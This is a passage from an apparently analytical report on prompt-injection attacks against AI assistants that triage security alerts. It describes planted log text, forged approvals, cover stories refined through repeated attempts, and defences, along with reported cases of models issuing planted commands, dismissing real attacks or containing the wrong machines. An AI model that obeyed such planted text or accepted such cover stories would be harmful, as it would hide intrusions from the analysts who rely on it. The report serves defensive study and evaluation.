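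The planted texts stayed fixed throughout the experiment, but a determined attacker could try several versions and keep the ones that work. Jia and colleagues evaluated existing defences more rigorously, including with attacks adapted to each defence, and found them less successful than earlier studies had claimed. Such an attacker may therefore achieve higher URRs than those measured under structured prompting and constrained output.

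### A higher figure from production models

Karanjai and colleagues reported much higher rates in a second experiment, LogInject, published in July 2026. They studied text planted in stored logs. Without defences, their attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%.

The attacks aimed to conceal the attacker's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take control of the model's output. Only concealment comes close to advice to do nothing. False alarms have almost the opposite effect, since they send analysts to investigate events that never happened, so an average that includes them can't serve as a URR. Even when concealment succeeded, the model could have left an event out of a summary without making any recommendation about it.

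Context stitching, which splits planted text across several log entries, succeeded 76.4% of the time. This is below the baseline average, so splitting the text seems to make the attack somewhat less effective.

Karanjai and colleagues then combined three layers of defence. Input filtering removes suspicious text before the model reads it, prompt hardening gives the model firmer instructions about how to treat the logs, and output validation checks the answer before anyone uses it. Together they reduced the rate of successful attacks by 90.4%, to 8.4%.

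The reduction to 8.4% was probably measured from a starting rate other than the 83.4% average across the models. If 8.4% remains after a 90.4% reduction, the starting rate was about 87.5% (8.4 ÷ 0.096), which is closer to the peak of 88.2% than to the average.

The residual rate is encouraging because it suggests that several weak barriers together can work better than prompting alone. Its value to a SOC depends on what else the filter and the output check block. A filter that removed every log entry resembling an instruction would stop many attacks, but it could also remove the database commands that identify the attack on the shop.

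### A lower figure from small open models

Emerging Evaluations Project tested five small open models that can run on an organisation's own computers. The planted text was in the user agent of a web request, and each model had to write a short summary of suspicious activity. Attacks succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

Qwen 2.5 7B followed the planted text in 26.4% of runs, Mistral 7B in 26.0%, Llama 3.1 8B in 13.8%, Gemma 2 9B in 11.8% and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Emerging Evaluations Project points out that a model might ignore the planted text because it is generally poor at following instructions or reading cluttered logs, which might also make it a poor assistant.

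The number of log entries and the form of the planted text mattered even more:

| Log entries | One planted entry | One planted entry disguised as a security event | Repeated planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

Excluding the two conditions in which the search step missed the planted entry, the overall rate rises from 16.1% to 20.7%. Repeating the message weakened the attack in batches of ten, possibly because several copies looked more like noise than a genuine instruction.

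This experiment counted an attack as successful if the attacker's contact address appeared in the summary. The address would be dangerous if an analyst sent incident details to it, but its presence doesn't mean that the model dismissed the attack. In the two successful outputs that Emerging Evaluations Project quotes, the model correctly reported a critical anomaly and urged further investigation, but directed the analyst to the attacker. The 16.1% success rate is therefore evidence that text in a user agent can control part of a summary, but it is little evidence of how often a model would recommend no action.

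### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Side by side, the results seem to suggest that production models are the most vulnerable and small open models the safest:

| Experiment | Models | What counted as success | Rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | Advice to take no action on an attack, or not to escalate it | 34% with forged authority, 39% with forged structure |
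| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Concealment, false alarms, extraction of information or control of the output | 83.4% on average |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | The attacker's contact address in a summary | 16.1% on average |

The different definitions of success in the success column are enough to rule out ranking the models by these results. Making a model repeat an address is easier than making it argue that an obvious attack needs no response, and a model could resist one but not the other. The experiments also used different planted text, prompts and logs. A fair ranking would have to hold all of these constant.

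The same words can amount to a different attack in another setting. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, including the source of the text, whether the attacker splits it across several inputs, and whether the user can see it. The source determines what access the attacker needs and which defences apply. For example, an attacker may need to be inside the organisation to plant text in an internal email, but not to plant it in the shop's web log.

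The average success rate also depends on which conditions the researchers include. With the same five models and the same kinds of planted text, Emerging Evaluations Project would have reported 43.2% if it had tested only batches of ten entries, and 0.4% if it had tested only batches of 100.

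## How wrong advice differs from a wrong label

A model can label the shop's SQL injection harmless, or label it an attack and still recommend no action. Either error leaves the customer list exposed, but a check that detects one may miss the other.

### Three errors behind a wrongly closed alert

The model may miss the attack altogether, see signs of it but label the event benign, or recognise the attack and still recommend doing nothing. In the shop, the errors might look like this:

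| Error | What the model writes | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the attack | "Ordinary product search. Benign. No action needed." | A detection rule or second investigation that doesn't rely on the model's reading of the log |
| Sees the signs but labels the event benign | "Database commands from an authorised test. Benign. No action needed." | A check of the explanation against the shop's list of booked tests |
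| Recognises the attack but advises nothing | "SQL injection. Malicious. No action needed." | A comparison of the label with the recommendation |

A contradiction between label and advice is the easiest of these errors to catch. If the assistant gives both, a few lines of code can hold back any answer that pairs "malicious" with "no action". Somebody still has to read the reason, because some of these pairs will be reasonable, for example if a firewall had already blocked the request. The check does not catch a missed attack or a wrong label, because "benign" is consistent with "no action".

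A missed attack often starts with a failed search. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested GPT-4.1 on replayed logs in October 2026. The model wrongly dismissed an attack in 602 investigations, and in 211 of them it had retrieved no records. Better searching might prevent many of those 211 errors, but fewer of the other 391, where the model dismissed the attack despite having retrieved some records.

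It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether the model missed something or misjudged it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical cases written by physicians. The model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazardous cases, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time. The internal activity therefore contained the information, although this doesn't prove that the model could have used it. A SOC sees only the output, so it has to choose its checks based on what the model writes.

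### Does advice fail when the label doesn't?

An experiment by Pandey and Bhujang seems to show that a model can give unsafe advice about an attack without labelling it benign. When GPT-4o-mini had to recommend a response, forged structure led it to give unsafe advice on 39% of the attacks (roughly 47), but it explicitly labelled none of them benign. A monitor that searched its answers for the word "benign" would have missed all of these failures.

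The experiment can't show whether the model recognised the attacks for which it advised no action, because Pandey and Bhujang requested labels and recommendations in separate tasks. A model asked only what to do may leave out its verdict, so the absence of "benign" from its answer isn't evidence that it judged the event malicious. Pandey and Bhujang describe the advice as concerning a "confirmed attack", but they mean that their program had generated the entry from an attack template, not that an analyst or the model had confirmed it.

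Comparing the two tasks gives weaker but still useful evidence:

| Planted text, no defence | Attacks labelled benign (labelling task) | Attacks given unsafe advice (recommendation task) |
|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | 68% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 39% |

Forged authority corrupted labels more often than advice, and forged structure did the opposite. With 120 attacks in each condition, both differences are too large to attribute to chance. Unsafe advice is therefore not just a wrong label carried forward, because then the text that corrupted more labels should also have corrupted more advice. A SOC can't assume that test results for its assistant's labels also hold for the assistant's recommendations.

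Some of the difference may come from how the questions are worded. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) asked DeepSeek whether to shut down a system immediately during a suspected ransomware infection, and the yes-or-no answer changed between prompts that meant the same thing. This is only one example, but if rewording a question can reverse the advice, asking two different questions can easily produce a label and a recommendation that don't match.

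The forged structure seems to have caused most of the 39% rate of unsafe advice. Pandey and Bhujang's attacks include suspicious scanning, which an experienced analyst might reasonably ignore, so some of the advice counted as unsafe could have been sensible. But when the planted text imitated encoded content instead, the undefended model gave unsafe advice on none of the 120 attacks. This comparison is only a rough substitute for a test on clean logs.

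Under constrained output, where the model had to choose one of three prewritten recommendations, the rates of unsafe advice and explicit benign labels were identical, presumably because the sentence recommending no action also counted as a benign label. A fixed format can therefore lower the rate of unsafe advice and also let a simple monitor find the errors that remain.

A direct test would be to prompt the model for a label and a recommendation on the same event, in the same answer, and count how often it labels the event "malicious" but recommends "no action".

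### When doing nothing is worth the risk

A model whose advice is always consistent with its labels can still give bad advice, because a recommendation has to account for what happens if the label is wrong, as well as for what the event probably is.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack, and *R* the cost of having an analyst review the alert. Closing the alert costs nothing if it is harmless and *M* if it isn't, so the expected cost of closing it is *pM*. A review costs *R* in both cases, assuming that the analyst recognises the attack in time to prevent the loss. Doing nothing is therefore justified only if

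*pM* < *R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* ÷ *M*

If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000, *p* must be below 50 ÷ 500,000, or one in 10,000.

A labelling system that picks the more likely answer uses a threshold of 0.5. If an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack, the label "benign" is probably right, but closing the alert has an expected cost of $150,000, compared with $50 for a review. A model that turns its best guess about the label directly into advice will wrongly recommend closing this alert, even without any planted text.

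*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives nearly the same rule. It counts a review as a loss only when the alert is harmless, which makes the threshold *R* ÷ (*R* + *M*). With the figures above, the difference is negligible. The paper assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.09. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated decisions on UNSW-NB15 with two conventional classifiers instead of language models. With a threshold of 0.5, one classifier, a random forest, missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. After they corrected its probabilities, applied the lower threshold and escalated uncertain cases, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms.

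The fall in missed attacks is striking, but the simulation combined three changes, so it can't show how much the threshold contributed. Chowdhury and Tanvir also judged the result by the same cost ratio they had used to set the threshold. Their simulated analysts always followed the rule, and they left testing with real people for later work.

In a SOC, the cost rule is very strict. The shop's 110 daily alerts include 10 attacks, so about 9% of alerts are real. Suppose a model correctly clears 90 of the 100 harmless alerts and wrongly clears only 2% of the attacks. The probability that a cleared alert is an attack is then 0.2 ÷ 90.2, or about 0.0022, which is 22 times the limit. To meet the limit, the model could miss no more than about one attack in 1,100.

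That conclusion depends heavily on *M*. Many attacks fail, and a SOC may catch others later. If only one missed attack in a hundred leads to the $500,000 loss, the average cost of a miss is $5,000 and the limit rises to 1%. The model with the 2% miss rate now passes. A model that misses 34% of attacks still fails, because about 3.6% of the alerts it clears would be attacks. Forged authority produced unsafe advice at that 34% rate in GPT-4o-mini. To close alerts automatically, a SOC therefore needs to estimate its own losses as well as the model's error rate.

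The cost of a review, *R*, isn't fixed either. If analysts already have more alerts than they can read, each extra review means neglecting another alert, and *R* has to include the risk of neglecting it.

### What an accuracy figure hides

If attacks are rare, average accuracy barely falls when a model starts to miss more of them. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 5 are attacks, and its model handles 970 of the 995 harmless ones correctly. If the model misses 2% of attacks, it handles 974.9 alerts correctly on average, an accuracy of 97.49%. If planted text raises the miss rate to 34%, the average drops to 973.3, an accuracy of 97.33%.

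| | 2% of attacks missed | 34% of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, on average | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy | 97.49% | 97.33% |
| Expected loss at $500,000 a miss | $50,000 | $850,000 |

The miss rate is 17 times higher, but accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. If an update also stopped the model from flagging two harmless alerts, its accuracy would go up, and the SOC might record the change as an improvement. Avoiding those two reviews would save $100, at $50 each.

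Ordinary errors also tend to occur in ambiguous cases, whereas attackers can cause these errors on their own alerts. A test set without planted text would show the 2% miss rate no matter how many alerts it contained. The SOC therefore has to measure the miss rate on attacks separately, both with and without planted text.

Routinely closing alerts can look reliable for the same reason. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, dismissing alerts after an empty search was right 937 times and wrong 211 times, and all 211 errors were missed attacks.

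### Models that name the threat and contain the wrong machine

A model can also fail by acting too readily, the opposite of wrongly advising no action. *OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tested for this failure. Each episode simulates an attacker who sends a phishing email, steals passwords, moves to other machines and then steals data. The model has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and to isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. A second model plays the attacker, and some of the evidence contains planted text.

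Four frontier models each played 40 episodes. When they acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but in 45% to 82.5% of episodes they contained at least one thing they should have left alone, often alongside the right target. Every episode includes a real attack, so these percentages don't measure how often the models react to false alarms.

Barnes concludes that the models detect threats well but lack restraint. Barnes's figures also allow a different comparison, which leaves out the episodes in which the model contained nothing:

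| Model | Episodes with no containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 72% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 70% |

Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment, but much of this apparent restraint comes from the 15 episodes in which it did nothing. In a post about the test, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), Barnes reports that the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. The same model therefore did harm both by acting and by failing to act on the same kind of incident. It is unclear whether Sonnet recognised the attacks it left alone, because the finding about correct identification covers only episodes in which a model acted.

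The scoring adds a point for each correct containment and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but subtracts nothing for a missed one. Barnes left out a penalty for missed containment because it could favour a model that isolates everything and so happens to include the right machine. As a result, a high score is poor evidence that a model will respond when it should. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a different scheme that subtracts 20 points for incorrect or missing containment.

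Neither scheme suits every SOC, because the relative costs vary. The cost rule also applies to containment. Suppose taking the shop's website offline costs $20,000 in lost sales and would prevent the $500,000 loss. Containment is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.04, whereas a review is worthwhile above 0.0001. An alert with a 1% chance of being an attack should therefore go to an analyst while the website stays up, so a model that can only choose between isolating the server and doing nothing would be wrong either way.

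Barnes later extended the test to eight models, with results up to February 2026. The share of episodes with a wrong containment ranged from 45% to 97.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The test settings may have contributed to these rates, since Barnes limited each output to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and didn't turn on extra reasoning, according to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026). Small differences between models are also unreliable because each was tested on only 40 simulated episodes.

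A rule that requires human approval for containment would stop many of the errors that Barnes counted, but it would not help in the 15 episodes where Sonnet never requested containment.

### When recognising a problem doesn't change the next step

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives safer advice after noticing a problem. This matters because a SOC might feel reassured when an assistant's summary mentions a suspicious detail. In the May 2026 experiments, models answered a series of questions about health, technical safety, finance or the environment as documents, some of them misleading, accumulated in the conversation. Models had to reconcile the conflicting evidence in one answer and give a recommendation in the next.

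In four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), acknowledging conflicting evidence was unrelated to giving safe advice. Human raters checked a sample and found that the rate of dangerous recommendations differed by at most about two percentage points depending on whether the model had acknowledged the conflict. Typically, a model that failed mentioned the conflicting evidence and then recommended the dangerous action anyway.

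Prompts that encouraged the models to discuss uncertainty made them acknowledge contradictions much more often, but the effects on safety were mixed. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty cut its rate of dangerous advice from 15% to 8% in the human ratings. In the automated ratings, no prompt made Llama-3-8B safer.

The exact rates deserve little weight because the main automated rater was a small model whose ratings barely agreed with people's and greatly overestimated danger. Yu and colleagues therefore present their work as a qualitative diagnosis. The scenarios were synthetic, and none concerned a SOC. Without special prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost never gave advice that the rater classified as dangerous. The study is good evidence that acknowledgement can fail to protect against bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in security work.

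Tests in other settings have found similar gaps. After recognising a person's crisis, the strongest model in *DistressBench* (2026) still took no step towards connecting them with help in 15.9% of conversations, and the weakest in 69.6%. Most of these answers offered incomplete or generic guidance, which is less serious than offering none. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied cases in which a model judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. Altering the model's internal activity could strongly change its stated judgement, but its preferred action changed much less.

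One possible reason is that a model fails to use what it read earlier. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and, just before they confirmed a harmful action, asked them whether to stop. They chose to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the current screen, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. A SOC assistant may similarly read the database commands early in an investigation and write its recommendation many steps later. Repeating the key evidence next to the final question might help, though this experiment didn't involve security logs.

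A team of agents can lose a correct finding too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which an analyst agent identified the compromised machine and objected that the lead agent had contained a different one. The lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final report named the right machine in its text but still listed the wrong one in the field for the contained machine. Software that read only that field would have missed the objection.

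*AURA-Eval* (2026) found that models acted more safely when their reasoning explicitly assessed the risk, and that the most common route to an unsafe action began with a failure to recognise the risk. But even when Llama-3.1-8B recognised the risk, about half of its actions were unsafe. This suggests that better detection would help a SOC but wouldn't remove the need to check the model's advice.

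Models can also turn a correct analysis into good advice. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's recommendations with what human defenders did during three short periods of an attack. The model recommended an average of 89% of the defenders' actions, such as disabling an account that the attacker had created. The sample is small, and because the defenders acted in all three periods, the test shows little about how well the model decides whether to act at all.

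### The case for calling it misclassification

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for a separate category of error. In triage, an alert is either closed or escalated, so recommending "no action" means closing it. The URR is then the false-negative rate, and the remedy is to penalise missed attacks more heavily and lower the threshold for escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat triage this way. In some systems, the label also determines the action. The basic language-model triage tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closes an alert when it gives a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7.

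The sceptic is largely right about such a system. A mostly accurate model can still be dangerous because some errors do more harm than others, and a SOC can account for that difference with established methods for correcting probabilities and setting thresholds.

The approach works less well when a model writes its recommendation as free text. A SOC can lower the confidence score needed for escalation, but this doesn't change a separate written recommendation to do nothing. The SOC would have to derive the advice from the score, or at least compare the two. Considering only whether to close or escalate an alert also misses the errors in OpenSec, where the models responded to a real attack by containing the wrong things.

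The cost rule also needs a value of *p* that the attacker can't influence. A forged approval lowers the estimate of *p* by making a real attack look authorized. Suppose, generously, that 999 of every 1,000 SQL injections that arrive with an approval note come from hired testers. The probability of a real attack is then 0.001, so closing such an alert has an expected cost of $500, ten times the cost of a review. Even a note this reliable wouldn't justify doing nothing, and attackers who learned that the model trusted such notes would soon make them less reliable by forging more.

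Finally, *p* can change during an investigation. For the shop's alert, checking the size of the server's reply takes almost no effort and could raise or lower *p* considerably. The cost rule implies that a model should look especially hard for such evidence before it dismisses an alert, because wrongly dismissing one is the worse error. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, four of the five standard approaches made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

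## Plausible excuses, adaptive attackers and newer models

Pandey and Bhujang's results don't show what happens when an attacker revises a text that fails, or when a SOC buys a newer model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a November 2026 preprint by Jérémy Canale, examines both cases using two Google models, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more capable Gemini 4. Fixed orders in the planted text hardly affected either model. Innocent explanations worked better, but both models also dismissed many attacks that carried no planted text.

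### A simulated company with 26 kinds of attack

Canale built a simulator of a company, based on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Together they produce about 415,000 log events a day.

The simulator adds 26 types of attack. In one, an unknown device connects to an employee's account. In another, an insider uses emergency access to production systems when there is no emergency. The simulator also adds harmless activity that looks similar, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage or backups copying large amounts of data at night. It records which events belong to attacks, so Canale could check every verdict.

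The models received alerts instead of raw logs. Detection software first picked out suspicious events, and a second program combined the signals about the same person, device or service into one alert with a risk score. In the two-day run behind the main results, this reduced about 422,500 events a day to 85 alerts. With each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background from company records, such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status.

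The model had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, never as an instruction. The prompt also included a statement that legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common, with examples such as nightly backups and on-call work. This is true of most SOCs, but including it may make a model more likely to accept an innocent explanation, so a different prompt could produce different results. A sufficiently confident "benign" verdict closed the alert.

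### Closed alerts and lost attacks

One attack can raise several alerts. For example, an intruder's laptop and the account they stole may each trigger one. If the model closes only the laptop alert, an analyst can still find the intruder through the account. Canale therefore counted the alerts the model wrongly closed separately from the attacks it left with no open alert in the analysts' queue.

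| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives a day, without and with the model | 32.7 → 2.7 | 32.7 → 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | 31 of 59 (53%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would save analysts a lot of work, but they also hid between a third and nearly half of the attacks that the detection software had found. Of the 73 attacks in the run, 34 never produced an alert that survived to this stage. Analysts would therefore have seen 22 of the 73 with flash-lite and 27 with Gemini 4.

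Even in this baseline, the simulated logs had instruction-like text in a tenth of the fields that attackers could write. Such text made little difference when Canale tested it separately, so it probably explains few of the lost attacks. The losses are also of the same order of magnitude as those in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, although that test counted missed alerts rather than whole attacks.

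Neither model cited an event that was absent from its input, so invented evidence didn't cause these mistakes. When Canale withheld the company records, the share of all attacks that survived flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives. The model evidently relied on facts about who normally does what, which is the kind of information a cover story is meant to supply.

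The percentages come from only 39 attacks in a single simulated run, and a difference of five attacks is too small to rank the models. They also depend on how closely the attacks resemble harmless work, which Canale decided when he wrote the simulator. He has released the code and results, so others can check those choices. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size, and its logs and records are more complete than most organisations could manage. A SOC with patchier records might miss more attacks, as flash-lite did without the background information.

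### Orders that changed almost nothing

Canale next planted five fixed texts in fields attackers can write to, including command lines, the titles of code changes and justifications for emergency access. The texts imitated orders to the model, a call to a software tool, a hidden comment in a web page and a request to turn off alerting. He ran each simulated world with and without the texts and compared the verdicts.

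When planted text filled every writable field of an attack's own events, flash-lite closed only one case that it had kept open without the text, and it kept open three that it had closed before. Gemini 4 closed none and labelled cases with planted text malicious. About a tenth of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so the text may not have caused flash-lite's single closure. The result agrees with the 0% success rate of direct orders against GPT-4o-mini's labels.

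Two differences could each account for much of the gap between Canale's result and the 83.4% average that Karanjai and colleagues reported. Their average covers a broader set of attacks, and the models they tested had no defences, whereas Canale always warned the model about untrusted fields. Canale himself regards fixed strings as a weak test.

### Cover stories and second attempts

In a stronger test, Canale had another model write text for fields the attacker controls, then try again with only the resulting verdict as feedback. The successful texts falsely described the activity as an authorised debugging session, a routine health check or maintenance with a ticket number.

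The test used 46 attacks from three simulated worlds. Each attack's own events contained a field the attacker could write to. Canale's budget ran out after he had tested Gemini 4 on 28 of the attacks, with at most four attempts per attack instead of eight. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without a cover story | 19 | 4 |
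| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Closed at the first attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tested |

The 56% excludes the 19 attacks that flash-lite had already dismissed without a cover story. With those included, flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks.

It is less clear how much the stories persuaded the model. If about a tenth of verdicts change for no particular reason, an attacker who keeps changing the text gets several chances at a lucky result. With an independent 10% chance on each of eight attempts, the attacker would succeed in

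1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

of cases, almost exactly flash-lite's rate. This doesn't prove that the stories were irrelevant. The 10% covers changes in both directions, and flash-lite's 22% at the first attempt is higher than luck alone would suggest. Gemini 4 also closed no further cases after the first attempt, which doesn't look like a series of independent chances. A comparison with harmless text added to the same fields would help to settle the question.

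If the model's verdict depends on small differences in wording, a SOC could ask it about several versions of the same alert and escalate whenever the answers disagree. This check may fail if the excuse itself misleads the model, because the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

The attacker in this test could also see the SOC's verdict. A real intruder normally can't, although they may guess it from whether their access continues. For an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback, the first-attempt rates of 22% and 17% are more relevant, and they are too close to show a difference between the models.

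About 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4 led the model to call the activity malicious. An attacker who tried one story after another on a live network would therefore set off repeated alerts, and Canale suggests treating such probing as a warning sign in itself.

An attacker could avoid leaving that trail by practising on a different model. Canale replayed 227 texts from the Gemini tests against a small model, Qwen3-4B, that he had trained for triage. It closed 28% of the attacks when they had no planted text and 36–40% when they included the borrowed texts. Cover stories can therefore work on a model the attacker has never queried, though the effect here was modest.

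### Why marking text as data doesn't make it true

The warning to treat fields as data addresses the risk that a model will obey the attacker's instructions, but a cover story doesn't need to contain any. Suppose the shop's attacker sends a browser name that describes the request as part of a booked security test. A model can follow the warning, treat the browser name as data, and still believe the claim. To reject it, the model needs to know whether the shop booked a test, and the warning doesn't include that information.

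Better formatting does not stop attackers from lying in the text they supply. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the fields that visitors supply from those that the cloud provider records, limiting the length of the visitors' text, marking where it begins and ends, and instructing the model to read it as data. These measures should make it harder to forge the end of a log entry or a message from the assistant's own software. But the paper also warns that a report can adopt the attacker's framing of events, which a short, clearly marked lie can still provide.

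Filtering out suspicious wording is no easier, because honest employees also write that they are doing maintenance or debugging a fault. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studied a different setting, the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, and found that a filter couldn't reject plainly worded false claims without also rejecting genuine notes.

Ignoring everything outsiders write would discard evidence of the attack along with the excuse. *SecFid* measured a similar trade-off in general tasks outside security operations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite resisted planted instructions in 54.5% of cases and kept 89.9% of the content it was supposed to keep, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them in 85.2% but kept only 67.7%. Across 48 combinations of models and defences, none was best on both measures.

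A SOC also cannot assume that a model will discount a text after noticing something odd about it. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), researchers planted notes on a disk image, a copy of a computer's storage that investigators examine for evidence. In one demonstration, the model identified the note, considered it and complied anyway. According to the paper, the same text can be a claim to a human examiner and an instruction to a model. A cover story is a claim to both, so an analyst who reads it in the alert may also believe it.

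### A training reward that favours closing alerts

Canale tried training a model on security alerts as an alternative to warning it about them. He used Qwen3-4B and alerts whose correct verdicts he knew from the simulator. He began with supervised training on labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model gives several answers to each alert and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

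The main part of the score depended on the verdict:

| Model's verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, so the alert closes | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

These numbers look reasonable, since the model loses a point for closing an attack and gains half a point for sending one to an analyst. But they also give a full point for closing a false positive and nothing for reviewing one. Let *p* again be the probability that the alert is a real attack. The average scores are

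closing: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

reviewing: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 0.5 = 0.5*p*

Closing the alert scores higher when 1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, which means *p* < 0.4. In that range, closing also scores higher than calling the alert malicious. A model that learned to maximise this score would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

The rule in the previous section gave a limit of one in 10,000. To reproduce that limit with the other scores unchanged, the penalty for closing an attack would have to rise from one point to almost 10,000. Even the looser limit of 1% would require about 98 points.

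Canale then tested the model on attacks it had never seen. He left ten attack types out of the training data, and four of them appeared in the test, in a total of 83 alerts.

| Training | Alerts on unseen attack types closed | Alerts on familiar attack types closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
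| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more attacks in all six runs, while a second pass of supervised training made it close fewer without letting through more false positives. The incentive to close would explain the first result, and the effect might be largest on unseen attacks because the model rates them least likely to be attacks. Canale presents this only as a hypothesis. He couldn't check the model's estimate of *p* because every trained version stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, as all the supervised examples had.

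His attempt to test the hypothesis was inconclusive. Raising the penalty from one point to five for closing an attack lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%, so the model should have closed fewer attacks. On the unseen types, closures fell from 57% to 43% in one repeated run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

This is partly because the training method scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same alert. If seven of eight answers send an attack to review and one closes it, the closure gets the same relative score whether the penalty is one point or five. The larger penalty matters only when the answers earn at least three different scores. A more fundamental change would alter which verdict earns the most, for example by removing the reward for closing an uncertain alert.

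There are other reasons not to conclude that reinforcement learning generally makes triage unsafe. When Canale trained the model on all the attack types, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts it wrongly closed from 27% to 16%, although he ran this version only once. In the runs on unseen types, the model had few examples to learn from, because its answers differed usefully on only 18 to 39 of 320 alerts in each run. Of the 83 unseen alerts, 56 concerned one type of attack, emergency access without an emergency, so the 43–86% range is better evidence about that attack than about new attacks in general.

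### Do newer models resist better?

In Canale's adaptive test, before anyone added a cover story, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attacks (14%) and flash-lite closed 19 of 46 (41%). Cover stories succeeded within four attempts 17% of the time against Gemini 4 and 37% against flash-lite, but these rates rest on only four and ten successes, so chance could account for the difference. Canale also tested Gemini 4 at the end of a complete detection pipeline, where fixed rules limited which alerts it could close, and it lost far fewer attacks there.

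Tests of other recent models on security data suggest that newer models are not necessarily resistant. Shah counted how often models asked to fix faults issued the exact command planted in a cloud log. GPT-4o, from 2024, did so in 52.5% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, in 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the attacker's web address from it and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

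Shah also told the models to report their findings without making repairs. This cut the rate at which they issued planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which still issued them in 30% of trials. The restriction does not protect against wrongful dismissals, because a model can dismiss an attack in its report.

The incident simulation by Barnes points to the same difference between crude orders and text that fits its surroundings. GPT-5.2 never acted on the obvious overrides, but its violation rate was 25% for text written to suit the security context. For the other three models, the rates were 0–7% for obvious overrides and 15–20% for contextual text. Barnes counted a violation when a model used something from the planted text in an action, such as the name of a machine. Acting on the wrong target could misdirect the response, but it isn't the same as advising no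 action.

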